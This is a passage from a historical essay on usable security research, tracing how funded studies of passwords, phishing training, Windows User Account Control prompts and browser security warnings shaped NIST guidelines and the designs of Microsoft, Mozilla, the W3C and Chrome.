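Some of NSF's money supported people and organisations whose work continued beyond a single grant. Lorrie Cranor's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, which organised SOUPS, also trained researchers. In 2009 NSF gave the university a grant for a doctoral programme in usable privacy and security, under a scheme for training students across disciplines. The students learned both to analyse attacks and to design experiments with people. Few referees in the 1990s had been able to judge work that combined the two. Two of the students, Michelle Mazurek and Blase Ur, later became professors at the University of Maryland and the University of Chicago and set up their own research groups.

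The laboratory's work on phishing led to a company. NSF and the US Army Research Office had supported a project led by Cranor, Jason Hong and Norman Sadeh on how people decide what to trust online. The researchers developed a game that taught players to recognise fake web addresses, and a system called PhishGuru that sent people harmless fake emails and gave a short lesson to anyone who clicked. In 2008 the three professors founded Wombat Security Technologies to sell this kind of training to employers. In 2018 the security company Proofpoint agreed to buy Wombat for $225 million.

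The link from grant to company is unusually well documented because the researchers who received the money also founded the business, but this does not show whether the product reduced harm. *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2009) tested PhishGuru on 515 people at Carnegie Mellon. Trained participants were less likely than the control group to give information to fake sites, and the difference persisted after 28 days. However, several of the researchers had a stake in Wombat, and Caputo and colleagues found in their trial at a different organisation that many employees did not read the training. The sale price is evidence that employers wanted to buy training, but they may do so to satisfy an auditor as well as to stop attacks.

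The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, has its own usable security researchers, including specialists in human factors, in a programme now called Human-Centered Cybersecurity. In 2014 Yee-Yin Choong, Mary Theofanos and a colleague reported a survey of how 4,573 employees of the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, managed their passwords at work. The survey gave NIST evidence about some of the people who would have to follow its rules.

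Britain set up the Research Institute in Science of Cyber Security (RISCS) in 2012, with £3.8 million from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and other public bodies. University College London hosted it, and Sasse was its first director. GCHQ also gave official security advice, whereas NSF writes no security rules and had to rely on other agencies to use the research it funded.

### What the password studies found

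In 2004 NIST published its *Electronic Authentication Guideline* for federal agencies on checking the identity of people who use their online services. Many companies followed it too. An appendix by William Burr and his colleagues included a formula for estimating how hard a password is to guess, measured in bits. Each additional bit roughly doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character was worth 4 bits, each of the next seven was worth 2, and each character from the ninth to the twentieth was worth 1.5. The formula added 6 bits if the system required capital letters and non-alphabetic characters, and up to 6 more if it rejected dictionary words.

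An eight-character password that met both requirements therefore scored 4 + 14 + 6 + 6 = 30 bits. A 16-character password with no other restriction also scored 4 + 14 + 12 = 30 bits, so by this estimate an organisation could choose either rule. Most chose the first, which is why so many websites required a capital, a digit and a symbol.

Burr's team had little data on real passwords, but later researchers had a great deal, partly from stolen password lists. In 2009 an attacker took about 32 million passwords from RockYou, a maker of games for social networks, and they ended up online. For *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues (2010) ran cracking software against this list and others. They found that NIST's formula was not a valid measure of security, because people meet composition rules in predictable ways. Someone who has to add a capital letter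 and a digit will usually put the capital first and the digit last, so an attacker can try those arrangements first.

Stolen password lists rarely show what similar people would have done under a different rule. Komanduri, Shay and colleagues (2011) tested this experimentally in *Of Passwords and People*. They recruited about 5,000 people online, assigned them to different rules, asked them to create a password for an imagined email account, and invited them back two days later to enter it again. Passwords of at least 16 characters were less predictable than eight-character passwords that had to include several kinds of character, and participants found them easier to create and remember.

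The 2011 study estimated password strength statistically. *Guess Again (and Again and Again)* (Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues, 2012) measured it more directly, by calculating how many guesses a well-trained cracking program would need to reach each of 12,000 passwords collected under seven sets of rules. The 2004 formula had scored the simple 16-character rule and the complicated eight-character rule equally, but the 16-character rule gave better protection against an attacker who could make very many guesses.

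All of these participants had invented a password for an account that did not exist, so they might have taken less care than with a real one. Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues (2013) examined this in *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University*, using the real passwords of more than 25,000 people at Carnegie Mellon. The researchers never saw the passwords; their programs ran on protected machines and returned only aggregate results. Passwords from the online experiments resembled the real ones more consistently than did stolen passwords that happened to satisfy the same rules. This is good evidence that the experiments were realistic, at least for a university.

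The evidence on forced expiry came from the University of North Carolina, which had required a new password every three months. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) used the password histories of more than 10,000 closed accounts there. Expiry is meant to lock out an attacker who has learned the old password. To test whether it did, the researchers listed common changes, such as increasing a number or replacing a letter with a symbol, and wrote a program that tried the most likely ones first.

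The researchers could test 7,752 accounts. For 17% of them, the program could guess the next password from an old one within five attempts, which a website might allow before locking the attacker out. An attacker who also had a stolen file of scrambled passwords could find 41% of the new ones in about three seconds each. These figures are probably too high for users in general, because the team could include an account only if it had cracked at least one of the account's earlier passwords. This excluded people with very strong passwords. Even so, the results support what interviewees had told Adams and Sasse a decade earlier about using name1, name2 and name3.

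Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) showed in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* that expiry does little good even when people choose every new password at random. An attacker who needs a year to try every possible password is certain to find one that stays the same all year. If the password changes every three months, he can try a quarter of the possibilities before each change. His chance of failing all four times is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, so he still has a 68% chance of success. Changing the password more often adds less and less protection, and his chance of success never falls below about 63%.

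### From the studies to NIST's rules

In June 2017 NIST replaced its advice with a guideline that agencies should not impose composition rules or make people change passwords at regular intervals. Instead, agencies had to reject common and previously stolen passwords, and require a change when there was evidence that someone had obtained a password. In the 2025 revision, NIST changed the two recommendations from "should not" to "shall not", so under NIST's terms an organisation that ignores them can no longer claim to follow the guideline.

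| Subject | NIST, 2017 | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Required mixtures of characters | Should not impose | Shall not impose |
| Regular forced changes | Should not require | Shall not require |
| Change after evidence of compromise | Required | Required |
| Minimum length | 8 characters | 15 characters if the password is the only protection; 8 if there is a second factor |
| Check against common or stolen passwords | Required | Required |

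Every step from grant to guideline is documented for composition rules. The 2011 and 2012 papers both acknowledge NSF's grant for doctoral training at Carnegie Mellon, and the 2017 guideline's appendix on password strength cites both, along with the study by Weir and colleagues. Personnel also linked the research to NIST. Serge Egelman, who had run the discussion sessions at the first SOUPS as a student, was working at NIST when he co-wrote the 2011 paper. The 2017 guideline lists Choong, Theofanos and their colleague Kristen Greene as its usability authors.

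The link is weaker for password expiry. NIST's explanation that people make small, predictable changes to an old password matches the North Carolina findings, but the 2017 guideline does not list that study in its references. In March 2016, Cranor, then chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published an article on the agency's website that described the study and urged organisations to reconsider forced password changes. The commission therefore knew of the research before NIST changed its rule, but this does not show that NIST acted on it.

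In August 2017, Burr, who co-wrote that year's guideline, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of his earlier advice. He said he had wanted to base it on real passwords but could not get any. His account suggests that the missing evidence made a difference. A citation alone cannot establish this, because an author may add it to support a decision already made.

NIST might have changed its guidelines without the grants. Stolen passwords would have been available without NSF, and anyone with cracking software could have learned from them that composition rules work badly. Britain provides a rough comparison. CESG, the part of GCHQ that advised the public sector on security, told organisations in September 2015 to stop requiring regular password changes, nearly two years before NIST did. GCHQ helped fund RISCS, so British officials had a direct connection to Sasse's research,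 but they could also read the American studies. The two governments reached the same conclusion so close together that the evidence had probably become hard to ignore, which suggests that no single grant was indispensable. The experiments did add a tested replacement, because the stolen lists contained too few long passwords to establish that a length rule would work better.

Official guidance was also slow to affect the passwords most people create. Microsoft removed forced expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. But for *Password Policies of Most Top Websites Fail to Follow Best Practices*, Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022) created accounts on 120 of the most popular English-language websites and found that 45% still required particular types of characters. Three-quarters did not block the most common passwords, and only 13% followed all the practices the researchers had drawn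 from the literature. NIST's guidelines do not bind private websites, and a company that keeps an old rule may never learn how many of its customers responded with a predictable change, such as adding a 1 to the end of a password.

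## Early work at Microsoft, Mozilla and the W3C, 2002–2011

A password guideline has no effect until organisations adopt it, but the maker of an operating system or browser can change what its customers see. In the early 2000s Microsoft made the most widely used operating system and browser, and viruses had repeatedly embarrassed the company. On 15 January 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, sent all full-time staff a memo on "Trustworthy computing", reproduced in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). When employees had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security".

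Some of what he asked for would make security easier to use. He wanted developers to find security models easy to understand and build into their applications, users to know and control what companies did with their information, and customers to receive security fixes automatically. But he did not mention warnings or usability tests, or set any measure of whether people could use the protections they had. He hoped that customers would eventually never have to worry about security, and a company that expects to achieve this has less reason to study how people make security decisions.

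Michael Howard, whose book on secure programming had impressed Gates shortly before the memo, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the initiative's four pillars were security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Usability was not one of them, although Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group later included a Usable Security team.

### User Account Control

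Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC). Its best-known part was a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve an action before a program takes it. In *User Account Control*, Ben Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of developing the core of Windows, explained how UAC worked and what had gone wrong.

When an administrator logged in, Vista gave her two sets of rights, one for ordinary work and one for changing the system. Programs ran with the ordinary rights. If a program needed the second set, for example to install software or turn off the firewall, Vista dimmed the screen and asked her to approve. Users without administrator rights had to enter an administrator's password instead. The dimmed screen was a separate desktop that other programs could not draw on, so malicious software could not cover the prompt with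 a false publisher's name.

The prompts multiplied because of how people had used earlier versions of Windows. On 75% of machines the only account had full administrator rights, so developers could assume that their programs would have them too, and many programs required those rights unnecessarily. Vista ran some of these programs without a prompt, for example by saving settings in the user's own area when a program tried to save them in a system area, but programs that still asked for administrator rights caused a prompt. Parts of Windows also required rights they did not need. Mark Russinovich writes in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that users of Windows XP needed administrator rights even to look at the time zone. Vista fixed that case, but Windows components still accounted for about 40% of all prompts. People who ran a program downloaded with Internet Explorer, Microsoft's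 browser, often had to answer a warning from the browser and then another from UAC.

Microsoft knew this from telemetry, the usage data its software sent back from customers who had agreed to share it. It also tested the prompts in its own lab.

| Microsoft's measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50%, in Vista's first months | 33%, with Vista's first service pack |
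| Programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149, in August 2008 |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29, with the service pack |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91%, with the service pack |
| Laboratory participants who could say specifically why they saw the prompt | 13%, with Vista's design | 83%, with designs for Windows 7 |

The fall in the number of programs that triggered prompts was partly deliberate. Russinovich wrote that the main purpose of the prompts was convenience, not security. Without them, people would have switched to an administrator account and stayed there, and developers would have had no reason to change their software. The prompts gave developers a reason by annoying customers when programs needlessly asked for extra rights. Fathi credited developers' updates for much of the improvement, but also pointed out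 that people install less software as a computer gets older, which would have reduced the prompts anyway.

Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. The 91% approval rate is weak evidence of this, because most prompts probably followed something the user had just chosen to do, so approving them was correct. Fathi gave no figure for how often people refused a malicious program, which would be a better measure. The laboratory result of 13% is more worrying, since people who cannot say why a prompt appeared are unlikely to notice a suspicious one. Microsoft measured the improvement to 83% in tests of its own designs, and Fathi did not say how many people took part.

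Windows 7, released in 2009, let people choose among four settings, from a prompt for every system change to none at all. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that, by default, Windows no longer prompted users when they changed its settings, only when other programs tried to change the system. Microsoft did this by giving many Windows components administrator rights automatically. Microsoft also let people without those rights do more, such as install updates from Microsoft. The company expected users to see 29% fewer prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

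The quieter default exempted Windows components from prompts, and Russinovich acknowledged critics' observation that other software could use this exemption to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Prince (2009) reported in February that Microsoft had given in to another complaint and would require approval for changes to UAC's own settings. Otherwise, a malicious program might have turned off the prompts without the user noticing.

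Microsoft refused a popular request, made since Vista's test version, for a list of trusted programs that would never cause a prompt. Russinovich sympathised, but expected developers to write installers that added their programs to the list instead of fixing the programs. Users therefore kept seeing some prompts whose main value was to put pressure on developers.

Fathi attributed the redesign to telemetry, surveys, customer complaints and in-house tests, and cited no outside research. SOUPS had met three times by the end of 2007, but its only link to the UAC changes is that it came before them.

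### Two experiments on browser warnings

The evidence of a link is stronger for browser warnings. In late 2006 Microsoft released Internet Explorer 7 and Mozilla released Firefox 2, two browsers that warned people about phishing sites. Earlier studies had found that people overlooked or distrusted passive warnings, which appear beside a page without interrupting the user. Both browsers also had active warnings, which interrupted users and made them choose whether to continue.

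*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) tested these warnings on 60 people in Pittsburgh who thought they were in a study of online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards and email accounts to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from a shop on eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a fake email threatening to cancel the order unless the recipient followed a link, which led to an imitation of the retailer's login page. Microsoft agreed to add the imitation sites to its list of phishing sites so that Internet Explorer would show its usual warning.

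| Warning | People who followed a link | People who gave no information |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, active | 20 | 20 |
| Internet Explorer 7, active | 19 | 10 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 1 |
| None | 9 | 0 |

Across the two active warnings, 30 of the 39 people shown a warning heeded it, an adherence rate of 77%. Egelman and colleagues reported 79%, which does not quite match their table. The passive warning did no better than no warning.

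Internet Explorer's active warning probably did worse than Firefox's because it looked familiar. Half the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for less serious problems, such as an expired certificate. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those". Two others thought the site was broken. They never read the warning but closed the window each time it appeared and tried the link in the email again, four or five times in all. The warning still protected them because closing it also closed the site.

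The comparison between browsers is weakened because participants used the browser they already had, and Firefox users may have been more cautious to begin with. However, each active-warning group contained seven people with no technical experience by the researchers' test. The figure for Internet Explorer is also imprecise. Egelman (2007) reported interim results in July of that year, when only two of the nine people who had seen its active warning had ignored it. The final total was nine of nineteen, so apparently seven of the next ten ignored it. The final difference from Firefox is still too large to be plausibly due to chance.

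People had more reason to ignore certificate warnings. A website's certificate is a file in which a trusted organisation vouches for the site's identity. When a browser cannot verify the certificate, the site may belong to an attacker posing as a bank, but more often it is an honest site whose owner forgot to renew the certificate. For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues surveyed more than 400 internet users about such warnings, then designed two of their own. They compared these with three existing warnings in a laboratory study of 100 people, 20 for each warning. Participants had to look up information on their own bank's website and in a university library's online catalogue, and saw a certificate warning before reaching each site. They could get the information by telephone instead.

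| Warning | Adherence at the bank | Adherence at the library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 10% | 5% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 10% | 0% |
| Firefox 3 | 45% | 40% |
| New design, one page | 55% | 20% |
| New design that first asked what kind of site the user wanted | 40% | 5% |

A good warning should stop people at the bank's site but let most of them through to the library's, because an impostor has little to gain from someone looking for a library book. Both new designs moved in this direction. Firefox 3 stopped about as many people at one site as at the other, which suggests that its warning worked mainly by being hard to get past rather than by helping people judge the danger. Even the best design failed to stop nine of the 20 people who were about to log in to their bank. Sunshine and colleagues concluded that browsers should block dangerous connections outright and stop showing warnings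 in harmless situations.

Firefox 2 warned users with a pop-up box that they could dismiss with one click. Firefox 3, released in June 2008, replaced it with a full page and made people take several steps to add an exception for the site. It also added a button beside the web address that showed what the browser knew about the site's identity. The 2009 study came out more than a year later, so it is evidence about whether Mozilla's redesign worked, but it cannot have prompted the redesign. The 2008 study gave Mozilla little reason to change its phishing warning, since every participant who saw that warning heeded it.

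A member of Egelman's dissertation committee, who calls the phishing experiment "our study", wrote in Communications of the ACM that Egelman had interned at Microsoft the year before and helped design Internet Explorer's new phishing warnings. The post does not establish what Microsoft would have done without him, and its author had an interest in the study's success. Neither Microsoft nor Mozilla seems to have publicly credited either experiment with a change. The phishing study was part of the same NSF-supported project on trust decisions that led to Wombat.

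Mozilla's telemetry later gave more encouraging results for active warnings in ordinary use. *Alice in Warningland* reported that Firefox users clicked through about a tenth of its phishing and malware warnings and a third of its certificate warnings. Those figures come from later browser versions and from people who encountered the warnings during their own browsing, so they do not show that the laboratory results were wrong about the older designs.

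### Guidance that engineers would read

Microsoft's Usable Security team tried to share the findings of usable security research with product engineers. *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings*, by Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, describes how the work began. A group of Microsoft's security and usability experts invited product teams to present features they were planning, and noted what the teams needed to know. The most common questions were when a program should interrupt someone and what the warning should look like.

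The group drew on research from inside and outside the company to write a 24-page paper with 68 pieces of advice. The group then showed it to engineers and found that they did not have time to read it. Engineers also had to think about speed, reliability, translation and compatibility with older software, and warnings were only a small part of either security or usability. The group therefore reduced the advice to four words: Necessary, Explained, Actionable and Tested, or NEAT.

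The passive phishing warning in Internet Explorer 7 makes a useful example, because Egelman and colleagues had recorded how people responded to it.

| Principle | What it requires | The passive phishing warning |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Interrupt people only if the program cannot take a safe course itself or put off the question | The browser only suspected the site, so blocking it might have harmed an honest business. It could have waited until the user started to enter a password. |
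| Explained | Give people the information they need to decide | It made no recommendation. Some people understood that it concerned security but not what they should do. |
| Actionable | Offer steps that lead to the right decision whether or not there is an attack | People could only dismiss it. |
| Tested | Have many people inspect it, and run usability tests | It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone typing by then dismissed it by accident. This happened to six of the ten participants. |

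A better version might tell the user that the page may be imitating eBay to steal his password. It could advise him to close the page and type eBay's address himself, which is safe whether or not the page is fake. The recommended button would close the page, and a less prominent one would let him continue. This design would satisfy the first three principles, but only testing with users could show whether people noticed the warning and followed the advice.

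The team taught NEAT in a one-hour talk and gave engineers wallet-sized cards, slides with worked examples, a checklist and a "bug bar", a guide to how urgently they should fix each kind of usable-security problem. A second acronym on the cards listed what a good explanation should contain. The team later shortened it to SPRUCE: source, process, risk, unique knowledge, choices and evidence. "Unique knowledge" means information that the user has and the computer lacks, such as whether a wireless network belongs to the user's employer or to an airport. Tufts University has used SPRUCE in a class exercise on designing a warning about USB drives.

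The evidence that NEAT improved Microsoft's warnings is thin. Reeder and colleagues reported that product teams were using it and that awareness of usable security had risen. They found that engineers remember the acronym, "or at least remember that there is an acronym". They did not compare warnings from before and after the training, or from trained and untrained teams, although Microsoft's telemetry might have allowed either comparison. When Microsoft published the guidance, The Register (2012) accurately called it a watered-down version of what the company's experts knew, though the experts' full version had gone largely unread.

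NEAT has documented links to the research community. Rob Reeder co-edited the report on the first SOUPS in 2005 while at Carnegie Mellon, before Microsoft hired him. He and the rest of the NEAT team presented NEAT as a poster at SOUPS in 2011.

### The W3C's attempt at a common standard

Even a team with good guidance could improve only its own company's warnings, and people used several browsers, each with its own symbols for a secure connection. In 2006 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) set up the Web Security Context Working Group to find a common approach. ERCIM News' *W3C launched secure browsing initiative* lists the group's three aims: to agree on what security information people need from their browser, to find better ways of presenting it, and to make it harder for websites to imitate the browser's security displays.

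Mary Ellen Zurko of IBM, who had chaired the paper committee for the first SOUPS, chaired this group. Thomas Roessler of the W3C and Anil Saldhana of the software company Red Hat edited its specification. Johnathan Nightingale, who worked on Firefox's security interface, represented Mozilla. Egelman sent the group his interim phishing results in July 2007 and advised that a warning should interrupt the user, recommend a course of action and fail safely. The final specification similarly requires messages about a definite danger to interrupt the user's task. His email is a documented link between the study and the group, but other research supported the same conclusion, and the members might have written the same rule without his email.

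The specification became narrower as the group worked on it. The November 2007 version of W3C's *Web Security Context* covered the display of security information, safe procedures for entering data such as passwords, and good practice for website builders. By July 2008, the group had added the subtitle *User Interface Guidelines* and removed several features, including the advice for website builders. The remaining guidelines covered how browsers should show a site's identity and handle security errors. According to W3C's *Last Call*, the error rules were meant to leave users with as few decisions about trust as possible.

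In December 2009, the W3C asked browser makers to try out the specification. Zurko announced a revised draft the following March and attributed the changes to feedback from implementers, so some people had tried to build the specification or checked existing software against it. W3C's *Web Security Context* (2010) became a recommendation, the W3C's term for a finished standard, on 12 August that year.

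It is uncertain how far browsers adopted the recommendation. The group had based its rules on what it considered known best practice, so a browser could comply with some of them without changing anything. Firefox 3 already interrupted users with a full-page warning about bad certificates two years before the recommendation. Crediting the recommendation with a change would require a browser's release notes or a developer's statement that cites it, and neither seems to be publicly available. The group's public mailing list for comments received only one message in August 2012, which suggests that few developers were still discussing the recommendation by then.

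The W3C group wanted to leave users with fewer decisions, as Microsoft and Google did, but it could not make browser makers follow its recommendations. Microsoft's Windows team had far more control over its own product. When its data showed that Windows was causing many of the prompts, the team could change which tasks needed administrator rights, test a new prompt in its laboratory and ship both to customers. It could also use prompts to put pressure on other developers. Google later had similar control when it redesigned Chrome's warnings.

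A product team had less influence over what people learned elsewhere. Microsoft could make its phishing warning look different from its certificate warning, but it could not decide what a padlock meant in Firefox or Opera. The W3C could ask all three browser makers to agree on the padlock's meaning. Any of them could refuse, and might have good reason to if its own tests favoured a different design.

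## In-house teams at Chrome and Android, 2012–2026

Google released the Chrome browser in 2008, and by 2013 it was testing security warnings on far more people than a university laboratory could recruit. Adrienne Porter Felt, who now uses the first name Adriana, led much of this work. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, she had studied whether permissions in Chrome and in Android, Google's operating system for phones, were useful to users or developers. She received her doctorate in 2012 and was a research scientist at Google a year later, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*. A biography for one of her later talks credits her with founding Enamel, Chrome's usable security team.

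Enamel was an in-house team within Chrome Security. *Security UX*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes work on warnings about malicious sites and downloads, help with passwords, the display of a site's identity, and permissions. In 2017 the IEEE Computer Society described Felt's job as a mix of building interfaces, designing experiments, analysing data and managing people.

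The team's size does not seem to be public. Felt's slides for two talks, *Improving Chrome's Security Warnings* and *Improving SSL warnings*, credit nine and 14 collaborators, but these are not staff lists. Some of the collaborators brought expertise from earlier work on warnings. Robert Reeder had worked on the NEAT guidance at Microsoft, and Hazim Almuhimedi of Carnegie Mellon had co-authored the 2009 certificate-warning experiment.

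Enamel also worked directly on the browser's code. Google's *Chrome Security UI Surface List* (2017) lists the places where Chrome showed security information, from the lock beside the web address to a website's request to use the camera. Each entry has spaces for the relevant code, the steps that make the item appear and the automated tests that check it, though many spaces are empty and the list is marked as unmaintained. Unlike Serge Egelman, who in 2007 could only email his phishing results to a standards group, Enamel could write a new warning, show it to a small share of Chrome's users after an internal review, and measure what they did.

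### Why Chrome's certificate warning did badly

The team's best-documented project began with a study in which Chrome compared poorly with Firefox. Felt wrote the study, *Alice in Warningland*, in 2013 with Devdatta Akhawe, a Berkeley student who had added the measurements to Firefox as an intern at Mozilla. They used telemetry from both browsers to count responses to 25.4 million warnings. The click-through rate, the share of warnings that people bypassed, was 70.2% for Chrome's certificate warning and 33.0% for Firefox's. Chrome's rate was based on 16.7 million warnings, but Firefox's was based on fewer than 11,000, all shown to people testing pre-release versions.

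*Alice in Warningland* gave several reasons why the 37-point gap did not mean that Firefox's warning was twice as good. Chrome did not let anyone go past a certificate warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so its click-through rate left out some of the sites where people would probably have been most careful. That could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered a decision to continue, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site and continued to another nine times would therefore have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

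To find out how much the warning's design mattered, Google showed six alternatives to a small share of Chrome users for ten days in August 2013. One was a copy of Firefox's warning, used with permission from Johnathan Nightingale, who had written it and represented Mozilla in the W3C group. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues reported the results from 130,754 warnings in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*.

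| Warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| With a drawing of a policeman | 68.9% |
| With a drawing of a criminal | 66.5% |
| With a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning, without its human figure | 55.9% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning, in Google's colours and style | 55.8% |

The idea of adding faces to the warning came from psychology experiments in which people behaved more considerately near pictures of watching eyes. The faces made almost no difference to how people responded to the warning, perhaps because people do not think of ignoring a certificate error as antisocial. Firefox's extra click also deterred few people, since 98% of those who made the first click also made the second.

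Copying Firefox's warning lowered the click-through rate by about 12 points. The real Firefox also had a final pop-up box, which Felt and colleagues estimated might have lowered the rate by another eight points. The design therefore explained between a third and a half of the gap. By elimination, they suspected that the useful part was Firefox's wording, layout or default choice.

### The redesign of 2014

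The team's preferred aim for the next version was comprehension, which *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, divided into three parts. Suppose someone in an airport opens her bank's website and gets a certificate warning. She should understand that any attacker is somewhere on the network and has not taken over the bank's site. She should know that her bank records are at risk but the files on her laptop are not. And she should be more suspicious than if the same error appeared on a neglected hobby site, because banks usually look after their certificates. If people could not understand all this, the team wanted them to at least turn back.

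The old warning referred to a certificate from an entity that the computer's operating system did not trust. The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages and credit cards. On a standard readability formula, the text went from an eleventh-grade level to between sixth and seventh grade.

The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving the site. People who wanted to continue had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link. Felt and colleagues called this "opinionated design", because the visual design steers people toward one choice even if they don't read the text. In her slides, Felt graded the old and new versions against the advice in the research literature.

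| Advice | Old warning | New warning |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical language | F | A |
| Sixth-grade reading level | F | A |
| As brief as possible | B | A |
| Specific about the risk | A | C |
| Enough information | A | D |
| Clear instruction | B | C |
| Attractive preferred choice | F | A |
| Unattractive other choice | F | A |

The new text lost points because the recommendations conflict. A very short warning cannot also explain who might be listening, what they could read and how likely a false alarm is, and the team chose to keep the warning short.

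To test comprehension, the team collected 7,537 answers from people who had to answer a survey question before reading a free article online. Each person saw the text from one of five warnings in the same plain layout. One question asked whether ignoring the error while checking their email might put malware on their computer or let a hacker read the email. The second answer was correct, and 49% of people chose it with Chrome's new text, an improvement on 38% with the old text, but random guessing would have produced 50%. The other browsers' warnings scored between 36% and 39%, so they apparently led people towards the wrong answer.

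The new text did not improve the second part of comprehension. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the error on Facebook, 75% of respondents chose every option on the list, including their bank statements and the documents on their computer. Just 12% chose only the intended answer, friends' photos. On the third part, respondents rated an attack as more likely when paying bills than when watching films, regardless of which warning they read.

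The team then tested adherence on users of pre-release versions of Chrome. The trial ran from 24 June to 24 July 2014.

| Text | Design | Adherence | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

Changing the text alone raised adherence by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Changing the design as well raised it by another 26.2 points. In ordinary use, people made half of their decisions about Chrome's certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds, which leaves little time for reading. The experiment did not test the new design with the old text, so it does not show whether the design would have worked as well with the jargon left in.

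Google released the grey version to everyone in Chrome 37 in August 2014, before the paper appeared in 2015. In the last month of the old warning, adherence among ordinary users who shared statistics was 37%, measured over 24.7 million warnings. It rose to 62% after the release and was still 61% around the new year. Other changes at the same time could have contributed to the rise, but the result agrees with the randomised trial. Because the effect lasted, novelty is unlikely to be the main explanation.

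The safety benefit is harder to measure, because the telemetry did not record whether a warning was due to an attack or a false alarm. The extra people who turned back therefore include many who would have come to no harm. Some may also have switched to another browser to reach the site. The team could not measure that directly, so it watched Chrome's help pages for complaints from people who could not find the link to continue, and found none. Felt and colleagues were still disappointed, because they cared more about comprehension than adherence and had achieved only adherence.

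The link between earlier research and this redesign is well documented. The paper cites the 2009 certificate experiment and Microsoft's NEAT among its sources for the advice to emphasise one course of action, and people who had worked on both contributed to Chrome's warnings. But the trial compared warnings, not browser teams that had and had not read the research, so it can't show whether Google's designers would have tried a bright button anyway. They might have, since commercial websites had long used one to steer customers. Following the advice to use simple language, which had at least as much research behind it, barely affected what people did.

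### Removing the causes of warnings

Making warnings more persuasive has drawbacks as well as benefits if most of them are false alarms. Sunshine and colleagues had wanted browsers to stop warning people in harmless situations, and Enamel also worked on this problem. Felt began her talk on certificate warnings with three goals, the first of which was to warn people only when they were under attack.

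Adrienne Porter Felt had expected most false alarms to come from careless website owners. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (2017), her team and its collaborators examined over 300 million certificate errors in Chrome and found that more than half came from the user's own computer or network, according to her Google Research page. Certificates have start and end dates, so a laptop whose clock is a year slow may reject valid ones. Wi-Fi login pages, antivirus programs and school filters can also cause errors. The researchers could diagnose about two-thirds of the error reports automatically, and Google changed Chrome to deal with some of the causes. When the clock is wrong, telling people to correct it helps them more than frightening them with a warning about attackers.

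The team also studied how long Chrome should remember that someone had clicked through a warning. People who see the warning every time learn that it is a nuisance, but if Chrome never shows it again, one mistake becomes permanent. *A Week to Remember* reports a field experiment that tested six rules over several months. Google put the most promising one, which remembers the decision for a week, into Chrome 45.

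A university could have recommended these changes but not made them. They also suggest that usability researchers can sometimes do more by finding out why a warning appears than by rewriting it. By 2018 the team had surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had seen a real warning. People's reasons for heeding or ignoring it varied so much with the situation that no single flaw, such as habit, explained the failures. In an earlier experiment on malware warnings, described in Felt's slides, participants also judged the warning by what they already thought of the site. 5% would have continued to a little-known site, compared with 38% to a reputable one such as YouTube.

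### From the green lock to "Not secure"

Most of the time, a browser has no reason to interrupt the user and just shows a small symbol beside the address. In Chrome, a green lock meant HTTPS, an encrypted connection to a site whose certificate the browser had checked. For ordinary HTTP, which anyone on the network can read or alter, Chrome showed a symbol like a blank sheet of paper. The team began to doubt these symbols after meeting technically skilled people in India who did not connect them with security, and then learning that an author's American sibling was confused too.

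Felt, Reeder and colleagues presented *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* at SOUPS in 2016. They first asked 1,329 Chrome users what a symbol meant just after they had visited a page that displayed it. Almost everyone who was asked about the lock mentioned security in some form. Of those asked about the HTTP symbol, only 21% said the page was not secure, 24% described the menu that opens when someone clicks it, and 1.5% thought the page was secure. Nine-tenths of the respondents were men, and many had come from technology news sites, so the general public probably understood less.

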